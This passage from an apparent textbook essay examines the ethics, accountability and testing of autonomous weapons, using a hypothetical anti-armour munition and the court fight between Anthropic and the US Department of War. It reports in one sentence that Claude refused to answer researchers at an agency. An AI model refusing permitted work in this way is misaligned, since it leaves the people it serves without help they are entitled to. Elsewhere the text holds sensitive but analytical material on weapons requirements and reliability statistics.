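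In Miller's more technical version, software can follow only a physical stand-in for a moral rule, such as shooting at two-legged figures that carry weapons, wear light-blue uniforms and are not close to other figures. He believes that no such stand-in reliably matches the moral facts, partly because the rules of war, unlike those of chess, use terms such as "proportionate" that people have to reinterpret as weapons and battles change. He therefore rejects weapons that nobody can override but would allow supervised ones under strict conditions.

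The best reply is that older weapons do not deliberate either. A shell cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, and gunners who fire at a map reference may never think about the individuals there. We do not usually say that the gunners delegated the killing to the shell, because a person decided to fire it. A defender can say the same of the commander who launches the munition. Critics can answer that the gunners chose where the shell would land, whereas the commander chose twelve square kilometres and left the software to pick a victim. That difference is real, but it matters less if the software is designed to detect tanks, which are military objectives by nature. The objection is much stronger against a weapon that chooses among people, because its software would have to replace a person's judgment about each of them.

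There is also a moral case for using these weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argued in 2010 that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, and it does not take revenge. If a weapon killed fewer civilians than the alternatives, commanders might have a duty to use it, because it would be hard to justify to a bereaved family why the army had a safer weapon and chose not to use it.

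This argument depends on the "if". Miller cites Arkin's work but says researchers have found no systematic link between moral facts and anything a machine can detect. The comparison also has to be fair, because a human crew with the same sensors and more time might do better than either the machine or a frightened soldier. And a weapon that makes attacks cheaper may lead to more of them. If it halves the civilian deaths per strike but commanders order three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 50%. Defenders can reply that commanders control the number of strikes and should not abandon a safer weapon just because they might overuse it. That would be a good reply if realistic tests had shown that the weapon was safer.

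Assigning responsibility to another person cannot settle this disagreement. An engineer who thinks it is always wrong to delegate killing to a machine should not join the project.

### A supplier that refused two uses

Companies, too, can refuse some uses of a product while selling it for others. Anthropic, the American maker of the language model Claude, tried this with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but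 kept those two.

Anthropic's main reason for its limits on weapons work was reliability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet dependable enough for this work, given how serious a mistake might be. He wrote that the limits came from what the company knew about how its models fail and that he was not second-guessing military operations. Anthropic also objected on principle because it believed that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

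The department's main objection was to a company having a say in military operations. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February 2026, but said other suppliers had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The department's spokesman had said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides may have disagreed less about using such weapons than about who had the right to rule them out.

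On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Two courts have since ruled on these measures under different laws.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin found in the California case that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the company did not meet that law's definition of a supply chain risk. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose such sweeping penalties.

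On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only that the department's concern be reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and officials feared that people might die if it refused during an operation. According to Lin's ruling, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, which makes the incident look less serious. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed with the majority's holding that the act does not require bad intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026),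 the majority also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, although Lin had concluded the opposite from the same record.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. For now, the department can exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the act, but Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures.

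Claude's unpredictability was an argument for both sides. Anthropic gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one judge at the appeal hearing in May called the model "a fundamental black box" as a reason the government might want to keep Anthropic out. Lin wrote that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models.

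A refusal of this kind gives the supplier only limited control. Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically or see how the department used Claude, so it would have had little power over any particular strike. But it could tell officials what it knew about Claude's reliability. Once Amodei had told them in writing that Claude was not reliable enough for a use, they could no longer claim ignorance, which by Miller's standard would make them more responsible if they went ahead. Refusing also carries a risk, since the work may go to a supplier who gives no warning.

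The appeals ruling may discourage other suppliers from setting limits. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a transport company would also become a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. A munition's manufacturer should therefore state the uses it refuses before it signs the contract. The contract also needs to settle who can reopen those limits and how the customer can switch to another product if the two sides cannot agree, because Anthropic had stated its limits in advance and its customer later came back to change the terms.

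### The munition hits a bus

Suppose the munition, searching the same farmland, classifies a country bus as an armoured carrier, dives on it and kills eleven people. Who answers for the deaths would depend on what had gone wrong beforehand, and the wreckage would not show that.

The specification may have allowed the mistake. It permitted one for every 200 large civilian vehicles, the engineers met that figure and the testers confirmed it. In that case, the people who wrote the requirement and the official who accepted the figure have to defend it. If they copied it from a weapon meant for empty desert, they are to blame for the deaths, and so is any engineer who saw the problem and kept quiet. If they weighed the figure against the likely traffic, and human crews would have done no better, Simpson and Müller would say that nobody did wrong. The state would still owe the families an explanation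 and compensation.

If the testers knew that the munition would fly near roads but had no buses on the test range, they answer for the omission. They have a good defence if they asked for buses and a manager refused to pay, in which case the manager answers for it. They also have a good defence if their report said that they had tested without buses. An official who read this and still approved the munition for use on farmland would bear most of the responsibility.

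A third possibility is that the version the testers reported on could tell buses from carriers, but an engineer later released an update to improve detection under camouflage nets and nobody repeated the tests. The person with the power to release software answers for that, along with anyone who called the update "minor" to avoid a delay. The testers and the commander are not to blame, because the report was true of the version tested and the commander relied on it with no sign that the software had changed. If nobody on the project had the power to hold an update back, the head of the project answers for not giving someone that power.

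Or the commander may have used the munition outside its operating envelope. It was approved only for areas without civilian traffic, but the commander marked out an area that contained a main road on market day. The commander answers for the strike, as does any superior who knew of the limit and ordered the launch. If the limit appeared only on page 90 of a manual and no instructor had mentioned it, those in charge of training share the blame. The operator shares the blame only if the video showed a recognisable bus in time to stop the dive.

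The Patriot accidents had several causes, and the bus strike might too. If the testers omitted something and the commander ignored the limit, neither failure would excuse the other.

### A record of named owners

Investigators can sort out these cases only if they know who was supposed to do what. That is hard to reconstruct after a strike, when everyone involved has a reason to play down their role. A project can record these duties before building starts and name the person who holds each post.

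| Decision | Owner | What the owner writes down | When the owner must look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the weapon may be wrong, and in what traffic | Senior requirements officer | The figure, the reasons for it and who bears the risk | The army wants a new target or terrain |
| What the software learns from and when it strikes | Chief software engineer | Types of vehicle in the training images, and known confusions | Any change to the software or sensors |
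| What the tests cover | Head of operational testing | Conditions tried, conditions left out and why | The planned use changes |
| Whether to release an update | An officer outside the development team | The version, and the tests repeated on it | Every update |
| Where and how units may use the weapon | Approving official | The operating envelope, and the gaps in testing that the official accepted | An accident or near miss, or a fixed date |
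| Whether commanders know the limits | Head of training | Who has learned about which version | A new version or a new limit |
| What the operator can be expected to stop | Chief interface designer | Seconds available, and how operators did in trials | Trials show that operators judge too late |
| Which uses the supplier refuses | A company director | The uses, the reasons and who can reopen them | Either side wants to change the contract |

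The table does not include the commander and operator of a particular mission because nobody can name them years ahead. They sign for their own decisions at launch, and the responsibilities assigned in the table determine what they will know by then.

Each owner needs the authority to stop the project from going further until their item is settled, and enough money and staff to do the work. Otherwise the record will create new crumple zones, such as a junior tester named as responsible for a test that the tester could never have paid for. Owners should also sign for themselves. If nobody qualified is willing to sign for the error rate, the head of the project finds this out while it is still cheap to change the design.

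As in the naval custom, the head also owns every decision that the table leaves out, and so has a strong reason to look for missing rows. Officers change posts every few years, but a munition may stay in service for decades, so a departing owner should go through each item with a successor, who then signs for it.

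## Writing moral and legal limits into the design

The owner of a limit can sign for it only if a test could show that the weapon breaks it. "The munition shall attack only armoured vehicles" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which vehicles count, how often the software may be wrong or what the munition should do if the radio fails. It also doesn't capture the laws of war, which normally protect an army ambulance or a carrier full of United Nations peacekeepers, even if the vehicle is armoured. Engineers therefore have to turn the principle into requirements, which are statements about the weapon that a tester can find true or false.

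### From a value to a requirement

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and other researchers developed for computer systems in the 1990s, is one way to build moral and legal limits into a weapon. Designers decide early, while changes are still cheap, which human values a product must serve. Umbrello (2021), in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, adapts the method to autonomous weapons. His process starts with the context of use, then identifies the values at stake, sets design requirements and produces a prototype. Many designers also turn each value into a norm, or rule of conduct, before writing requirements.

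The munition's designers would first list the people it affects. The obvious ones are the commander, the operator, the soldiers it protects, enemy crews, farmers and bus passengers. The designers would find others by considering how its flight might end. If it finds no target, it comes down in a field with its explosive still inside, and a child may pick it up weeks later.

The designers then name the values at stake, which Umbrello divides into those a design should promote and those it must respect. The munition should promote the safety of the soldiers it defends, and it must respect the lives of civilians and the need for someone to be accountable for deaths. This distinction discourages designers from treating a farmer's life as something they can trade for better performance.

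A norm for protecting civilians might be "when in doubt, hold fire". To turn it into a requirement, engineers have to define doubt, for instance as a score below a threshold, and specify which civilian vehicles the testers will use to measure mistakes. Engineers can also trace a requirement back to the norm and the value behind it. If the engineers in the harvester case had done this with their threshold, they would have seen that lowering it allowed the weapon to kill someone despite greater doubt.

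Some of the people the method lists are hard to consult. A company can interview operators, but not the villagers near a battlefield that does not exist yet, so at best it can ask people who have lived through similar wars. Umbrello and the philosopher Ibo van de Poel warn that machine learning adds another problem, because software that keeps adapting can lose the values its designers built in. They would therefore extend the process over a product's whole life.

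A team contracted to design a weapon is also unlikely to conclude that nobody should build it. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz objects to asking what would make weapons legally compliant. She would instead ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. Value-sensitive design can raise that question, but the people who could act on the answer are usually ministers and generals.

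### Tracking and tracing

Designers who value accountability can draw on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which proposes two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not to humidity.

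The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that you know something only if your belief would have been different had the facts been different. A classifier tracks armour if, across a wide range of circumstances, it would report armour whenever armour was there and would not report it if something else were there. One classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, and more photographs of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. A requirement for the munition therefore has to specify the difficult cases, such as a tractor under a camouflage net or a tank in a farmyard.

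Tracking a commander's reasons takes more than recognising tanks. A commander would have a strong reason to spare a tank with children playing beside it, but the munition's software does not look for children. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can sometimes change the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists can have its own lane. Similarly, a rule can require commanders to launch the munition only into areas where nobody lives or works.

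The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame that person for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case, much like the harvester case, in which nobody meets this condition. The programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts the responsibility but overestimates the weapon because of a lack of training.

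Meeting both conditions doesn't make a weapon good. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for that reason, the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the blame is easy to trace. Tracing also requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, which seems too little if that person is an engineer who never speaks to the commander.

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turn the two conditions into four properties that a design team can work on.

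The first is an explicit "moral operational design domain", which adds the places where a system *ought* to work to the usual list of places where it *can*. The domain would exclude towns even if the munition could find tanks in them. The second is that the people and the software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. These are incompatible if, for example, the screen shows "armoured, 92" and the operator reads this as a 92 per cent chance that the target is armoured, when the number only measures how closely the image resembles the training images.

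Under the third property, a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. An operator who is authorized to stop any dive but has only four seconds of grainy video to judge it by has more authority than ability. The fourth property links people's decisions to the system's actions in both directions. People should know when they are making a decision with moral consequences, and an investigator should be able to trace a consequence back to the decisions that led to it.

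Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed these four properties through structured brainstorming among engineers, philosophers and designers, and illustrated them with self-driving cars and hiring software. They did not test whether systems with all four leave fewer responsibility gaps. They expect the moral boundaries to remain unclear because people disagree about them, so they want people, not software, to decide when a system may go beyond its domain.

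### The munition's requirements

The table turns "attack only armoured vehicles" into requirements for the munition. The figures are invented, and a real project would have to justify each one.

| Limit | What would count as a pass | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Area | No dive outside the marked area in any trial, even with satellite navigation jammed | The munition must leave a margin inside the boundary unsearched |
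| Time | Every dive ends within 40 minutes of the start of the search, and the warhead is safe a minute later | Tanks that arrive late escape |
| Target type | The munition dives only on listed models of tank and tracked carrier, and never on people | Wheeled carriers and new enemy models escape |
| Confidence threshold | At most one mistake per 2,000 large civilian vehicles, in the traffic and weather expected | The munition misses more hidden tanks |
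| Lost radio link | No new dive after three seconds without a signal, and a disarmed landing after two minutes | The enemy can defeat the munition by jamming |
| Abort | Operators get 20 seconds of clear video before each dive and stop at least 95 in 100 dives on wrong vehicles | The tank's crew gain time to hide or shoot |
| Showing what the software does not know | The display flags at least 95 in 100 vehicles of kinds absent from training, and the munition leaves them alone | It also leaves alone some real tanks with unusual add-on armour |
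| Logs | Investigators who did not see the flight can establish the software version, settings, images, scores and commands | The radio traffic may reveal where the operator is |

These limits can make the munition much less useful. Suppose the twelve square kilometres form a square and the munition's estimate of its own position can be wrong by up to 150 metres when the enemy jams satellite navigation. To be sure of staying inside, it must keep 150 metres from every edge, which reduces the area it can search by a sixth, to about ten square kilometres. Twenty seconds of video is also a long time in a fight, since a tank travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 220 metres in that time.

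The choice of threshold involves the clearest trade-off. At a score of 0.6, the software might find 90 tanks in 100 and mistake one large civilian vehicle in 200 for armour, as in the earlier specification. At 0.8, it might find only 75 tanks in 100 but mistake one vehicle in 2,000. Over a search that meets 60 such vehicles and no tank, the chance of an attack on one of them would fall from 26 per cent to about 3 per cent. An engineer should not decide alone whether that reduction is worth missing 15 more tanks in every 100.

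Neural networks, the software most often used to recognise images, sometimes give high scores to objects unlike anything in their training, so a high threshold does not solve the problem of unfamiliar objects. The display therefore needs a separate warning that the vehicle is of an unfamiliar kind. It should also show which parts of the area the camera has not covered and how old the last view of each road is, because an operator may otherwise assume a road is empty when the screen shows nothing on it.

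Restricting the list of target types to tracked vehicles would protect buses, but some combine harvesters also run on tracks. The software also cannot reliably detect a red cross painted on the side of an armoured ambulance, particularly from above at night. The commander therefore has to establish before launch that no ambulances, peacekeepers or friendly tanks are in the area, and the launch software can prevent the munition from being armed until the commander has confirmed this.

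A civilian vehicle that looks enough like a tank to fool the software will often fool a person looking at the same picture. The testers should therefore measure how many mistakes operators catch among vehicles that the software has already mistaken for armour. If the software is wrong about one civilian vehicle in 2,000 and operators catch 95 per cent of its mistakes, one vehicle in 40,000 should come to harm. The real number could be higher if the 95 per cent was measured on vehicles that are easier to identify.

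Other requirements support each other. An explosion would probably destroy any recorder that a small munition could carry, so the munition has to send its records by radio before it strikes. Because it may not begin a dive without a working link, investigators should have a record up to the start of every dive. If the army drops this lost-link rule to make the weapon harder to jam, it can no longer count on having that record.

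Tighter limits on the munition may lead to more civilian deaths if they make commanders stop using it and shell the same farmland with artillery instead. For each limit, the requirements officer should compare the civilian harm expected from the restricted munition with the harm expected from the weapon the army would use in its place.

### Leaving the judgment to people

The munition's requirements leave the moral judgment to people. The software looks for certain shapes inside a box, and the commander decides whether a box of that size, in that place and at that hour, is acceptable. Critics of autonomous weapons disagree with some military lawyers about whether a judgment made before launch is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro thinks a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, while Mark Roorda thinks commanders keep enough control if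 they follow NATO's existing attack-planning procedures.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have trained. A busy commander may not be able to weigh all of this.

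Good requirements reduce how much the commander has to guess. If the munition always stops when it loses the link, the commander knows what it will do under jamming. But no requirement can establish who is on the farmland. For that, the commander relies on reports that may be hours old, and forty minutes is long enough for a family to drive into the area.

### Building judgment into the machine

The alternative is to give the weapon some ability to recognise such a change and respond as a conscientious soldier would. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, recently adopted this view. In 2014 he chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from combatants. *Будущему оружию с искусственным интеллектом потребовался моральный кодекс*, Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Guardian interview, reports that he now thinks software can take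 account of whether a target is lawful, whether the weapon has identified it correctly and whether civilians would die. Omand would still keep the weapon under some form of human control.

The best-known design of this kind is by Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers. He described it in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. As ZDNet Korea's *[피지컬AI와 윤리] 킬러 로봇과 드론의 최종 통제권* explains, the design has four modules, including one Arkin called the ethical governor, which checks each action the robot selects and blocks or changes any that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement.

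The governor applies prohibitions, which forbid certain attacks, such as those on hospitals, and obligations, which come from the mission's orders and require attacks on certain targets. The robot may fire only if an obligation requires the attack and no prohibition forbids it. The governor then estimates the civilian harm from different weapons and aiming points and looks for a combination whose estimated harm is proportionate to the target's military value. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

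Before a mission, another module in Arkin's design, the responsibility advisor, shows the people in charge what the robot will be permitted to do and requires them to accept responsibility for it explicitly. An operator can override the governor during the mission, but the advisor displays the rules at stake and records the override. The advisor would help trace responsibility regardless of the governor's merits, and an army could add it to the munition now.

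The main criticism is that the governor can apply rules only to facts it already has. One of Arkin's simulations drew on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces held their fire on Taliban fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. In the simulation, the governor also blocked the attack, because its rules protected cemeteries. But it did not have to work out what a cemetery was or why one deserves respect. If the map had been wrong, the governor would have applied its rules just as consistently, and the attack might have killed many mourners.

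Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, reviewed automatic target recognition in 2010 and 2014. According to ZDNet Korea, he concluded that machines would not reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, or weigh civilian harm against military gain, in the foreseeable future. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, which weakens the first half of his argument when the target is a tank. It weakens the second half less, because better cameras may allow a more accurate count of the people near a tank, but that count does not determine how many deaths would be justified to destroy it.

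Defenders can reply that even a crude governor does no harm if it only forbids attacks. Blocking ten bad strikes out of a hundred is an improvement as long as commanders behave as they would have without the governor, but they may start sending the weapon into villages because it has one. Used only to forbid attacks, the governor is another way of limiting the weapon, and it could enforce several of the munition's requirements as prohibitions. The main disagreement is over whether its approval should ever count as a reason to attack.

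### Scoring ethical difficulty

If armies are to rely on such software, they need to know how well it handles hard cases. The *ASIMOV* page of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, describes a programme to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons. It evaluates systems against "military operational values", the principles that guide soldiers' actions and decisions in operations, and treats following the commander's intent as a key part of the work.

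DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. CoVar, for example, represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts. Its chief technology officer spoke of "a new mathematics of ethics" in Military Embedded Systems.

In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe more fully what such a score might look like. They acknowledge DARPA's funding but do not name ASIMOV. They start from the Pentagon's five principles for artificial intelligence, which call for systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break these down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours and finally 135 "observables", which are things a computer can check in a simulation, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. Value-sensitive design turns values into requirements in much the same way.

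Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on conditions such as rain, fog, time of day and the drone's altitude. A successful run earns only the rating of its easiest condition. For example, if flying at 3,000 metres rates at least 50 and light rain rates 20, a drone that succeeds in both conditions earns 20. This cautious rule stops a developer from claiming credit for a hard test when most of the test was easy.

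The next step of the calculation is less cautious. For each attribute, a drone's score in a run is the difficulty of the easiest check it passed. Diller and colleagues give an example with three checks of difficulty 30, 80 and 50. A drone that passes all three scores 30, but one that fails only the easiest scores 50. The failure appears in a separate figure, the share of checks passed, which falls from 100 to about 67 per cent. Diller and colleagues chose this method to keep successes and failures separate, but an official who read only the score would prefer the worse drone.

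Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadrotor that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. They varied the direction of approach, the concealment, and the density and proximity of civilians across 215 configurations. The drone recognised military and civilian objects well and usually completed its mission, but it was bad at refraining from marking targets close to bystanders, even in the easy configurations. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

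That finding is useful, and a test of mission success alone would have missed it, but it may be weak evidence about the drone's moral judgment. The conditions that Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target cover the detection score, several viewpoints and a consistent label, but not bystanders. The drone may have failed because nobody had given it a rule about them. The practical result was also a limit on where people should use the drone, which belongs to the first strategy.

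Much of what the benchmark calls ethical difficulty is how hard it is to see. A separate five-point scale rates finding an object in an open field on a clear day as easy and finding it among clutter in the rain as hard. But a wounded soldier reaching for what may be a radio is a hard case even in perfect light. Users can also adjust the tables that set the difficulty, so two armies could give the same drone different scores. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that each breakdown of principles takes a lot of expert work and that a simulation cannot show whether a physical kill switch works.

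Any overall score also has to weigh one value against another. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, want software to set these weights during large numbers of simulations. People would approve the measures beforehand and choose among the best options afterwards. They reason that a measure matters more if it helps to tell the options apart, and accept that casualties should therefore count for less if they are high in every scenario. That makes some sense for ranking the options. But if every option kills many people, the commander most needs to know whether to attack at all, and a method that gives those deaths less weight is a poor guide to that decision. Akay and colleagues also assume that someone has already found acceptable ways to measure ethical attributes, which is the problem ASIMOV set out to solve.

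### What official methods make a team produce

Defence ministries have mostly chosen paperwork over scores. Three of their methods show what a team might have to hand over.

Australian defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a non-binding technical report, in 2021 after a workshop with military, academic and industry participants. The British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in 2024 as a directive that its own teams must follow. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released its Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023 as a voluntary aid.

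| Method | What the team produces | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's *Method* | A checklist, a matrix of ethical risks and, for larger projects, a legal and ethical assurance plan | The person whom the matrix names for each risk |
| JSP 936 | An assessment of ethical risks, which the team keeps up to date as the system changes | A responsible senior officer, with higher risks going to more senior people |
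| US toolkit | Answers to a structured assessment, and "statements of concern" with a record of how the team dealt with them | The project team |

The Australian matrix would suit the munition's engineers best. A row might list "confuses farm machinery with armour", followed by an action, a date and a name, and the project needs a similar record of owners anyway. The British directive has more force because a senior officer can refuse to accept the risk. The American toolkit helps a team notice problems, but a team under pressure to deliver can record a concern and carry on.

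The team could not learn from any of the three whether one mistake in 200 is acceptable. Diller and colleagues complain that such frameworks, including the American toolkit, are mostly qualitative and offer nothing to measure. That is fair, though a general method could hardly set an acceptable error rate for a munition over farmland. The danger is that a team completes every form without writing down a figure. A reviewer can guard against this by asking, for each risk in the file, which test result would stop the project.

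### Requirements that fail in practice

Some bad requirements are easy to spot from their wording. "The system shall minimise civilian harm" sets no threshold, so no test can show that a system fails to meet it. Testers also cannot check whether a system is "robust", "appropriate" or "ethical" unless the document says how to measure those qualities. A precise number can be just as uninformative, since a developer can reach "ninety-nine per cent accurate" by testing only on tanks in an empty desert.

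An operator may also have a veto but too little time to use it. Suppose there are four seconds between the first clear picture and the impact. The video takes a second to arrive, the stop command takes half a second to return, and the munition needs two seconds to pull out of its dive. That leaves the operator half a second to recognise a bus. The system might still pass a test of the requirement "an operator can abort any attack", because a tester who knew what was coming could press the button in time. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and even that was not enough without a second source of information.

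Changes to a requirement should be examined as closely as its wording. If the software misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 900 and the limit is then relaxed from one in 2,000 to one in 800, the weapon passes without improving. There may be a good reason for the change, but the owner who set the first figure should have to explain it in writing, and the commander should be told about it.

A safety requirement listed without its military drawbacks is another bad sign. It usually means that nobody has consulted the units that will use the weapon, and they will discover the drawbacks themselves. Soldiers who keep losing munitions to the two-minute rule on lost links will ask for a way to switch it off, and an engineer who wants to be helpful may provide one. If the designers had discussed the rule with the soldiers first, the two groups might have agreed on a longer delay over empty desert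 and no delay over farmland.

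## Working out how much testing is enough

The munition's requirements allow at most one mistake for every 2,000 large civilian vehicles. Testers cannot observe that rate directly, so they show the munition a number of vehicles, or fire it a number of times, and work out which failure rates would make the result very unlikely. The calculation is simple, but testers need far more trials than most people expect.

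### What a run of clean trials shows

If the army fires the munition at tanks 60 times and it works every time, its true failure rate could still be well above zero. A weapon that fails on average once in 100 firings has a 55 per cent chance of completing 60 without a failure.

If each firing fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* firings without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

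(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 firings, *p* is about 4.9 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 such series of firings would finish without a failure, so testers say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 4.9 per cent. The calculation ignores everything else that people know about the weapon, so this does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is that low.

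A simpler version is 3/*n*, which gives 5 per cent for 60 firings. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The statistician James Hanley described this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise call an operation safe because none of their own patients has come to harm.

Testers can also start from the rate *p* they want to prove and solve for the number of trials, *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

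| Failure rate to prove, at 95% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 | About 9,490 |

If each munition cost 50,000 dollars, 2,995 live firings would cost about 150 million dollars. Testers can do much of the testing without explosions, by flying unarmed munitions over vehicles or feeding recorded video to the munition's software. But some rates are too low to confirm even with these methods. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

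A test that permits no failures also often fails good weapons. If the munition mistakes only one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a target, a fifth of the permitted rate, it still has only a 55 per cent chance of passing a test with 5,990 vehicles. A longer test with about 9,490 vehicles that permits one mistake would raise that chance to 75 per cent.

Testers have to choose between these plans before they start. Suppose a weapon's failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 firings. If the testers plan 2,995 trials but extend the test to 4,740 after seeing one failure, the chance that this weapon passes rises from 5 per cent to nearly 8 per cent. If engineers repair the fault before the testers continue, the count should restart from zero, because the earlier trials were of a different weapon.

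### How many alarms are right

To judge how far to trust the software when it identifies a vehicle as armoured, a commander needs to know the mix of vehicles in the area as well as the software's error rates. If a classifier detects 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones, the share of its alarms that are correct falls as the proportion of civilian vehicles rises.

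| Armoured vehicles among 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 20 | 19 | About 20 | 49% |
| 2 | About 2 | About 20 | 9% |

The classifier's error rates are the same in every row, but false alarms increase because there are more civilian vehicles to mistake for armoured ones. For 98 per cent of its alarms to be correct when 20 vehicles in 1,000 are armoured, it could flag only about one civilian vehicle in 2,500.

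Testers have good reason to use as many tanks as lorries, since a test with only 20 tanks would show little about how many the software misses. But it is a mistake to quote the 98 per cent from an evenly split test as though it applied to farmland. A test report should give the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that a commander's staff can combine them with the traffic they expect. That traffic can change within a day, and if an armoured column withdraws and leaves only tractors behind, every later alarm is false.

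### Trials that count for less than they seem

The formula assumes independent trials. Suppose the army fires six munitions a day for ten days, and each day's weather determines whether all six work or all six fail. The 60 firings then amount to ten trials, and ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent. The same mistake is easy to make with video. Twenty seconds at 30 frames a second contains 600 pictures, but they all show the same vehicle in the same light.

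Engineers can check how confident they can still be if their trials were not independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) provides a theorem for this and applies it to a target of one failure per 10,000 demands, which assessors used for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Even with independent trials, showing with 99 per cent confidence that a system meets that target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the confidence engineers may claim also depends on whether failures came one after another. That makes sense, because two failures in a row suggest a shared cause, such as fog.

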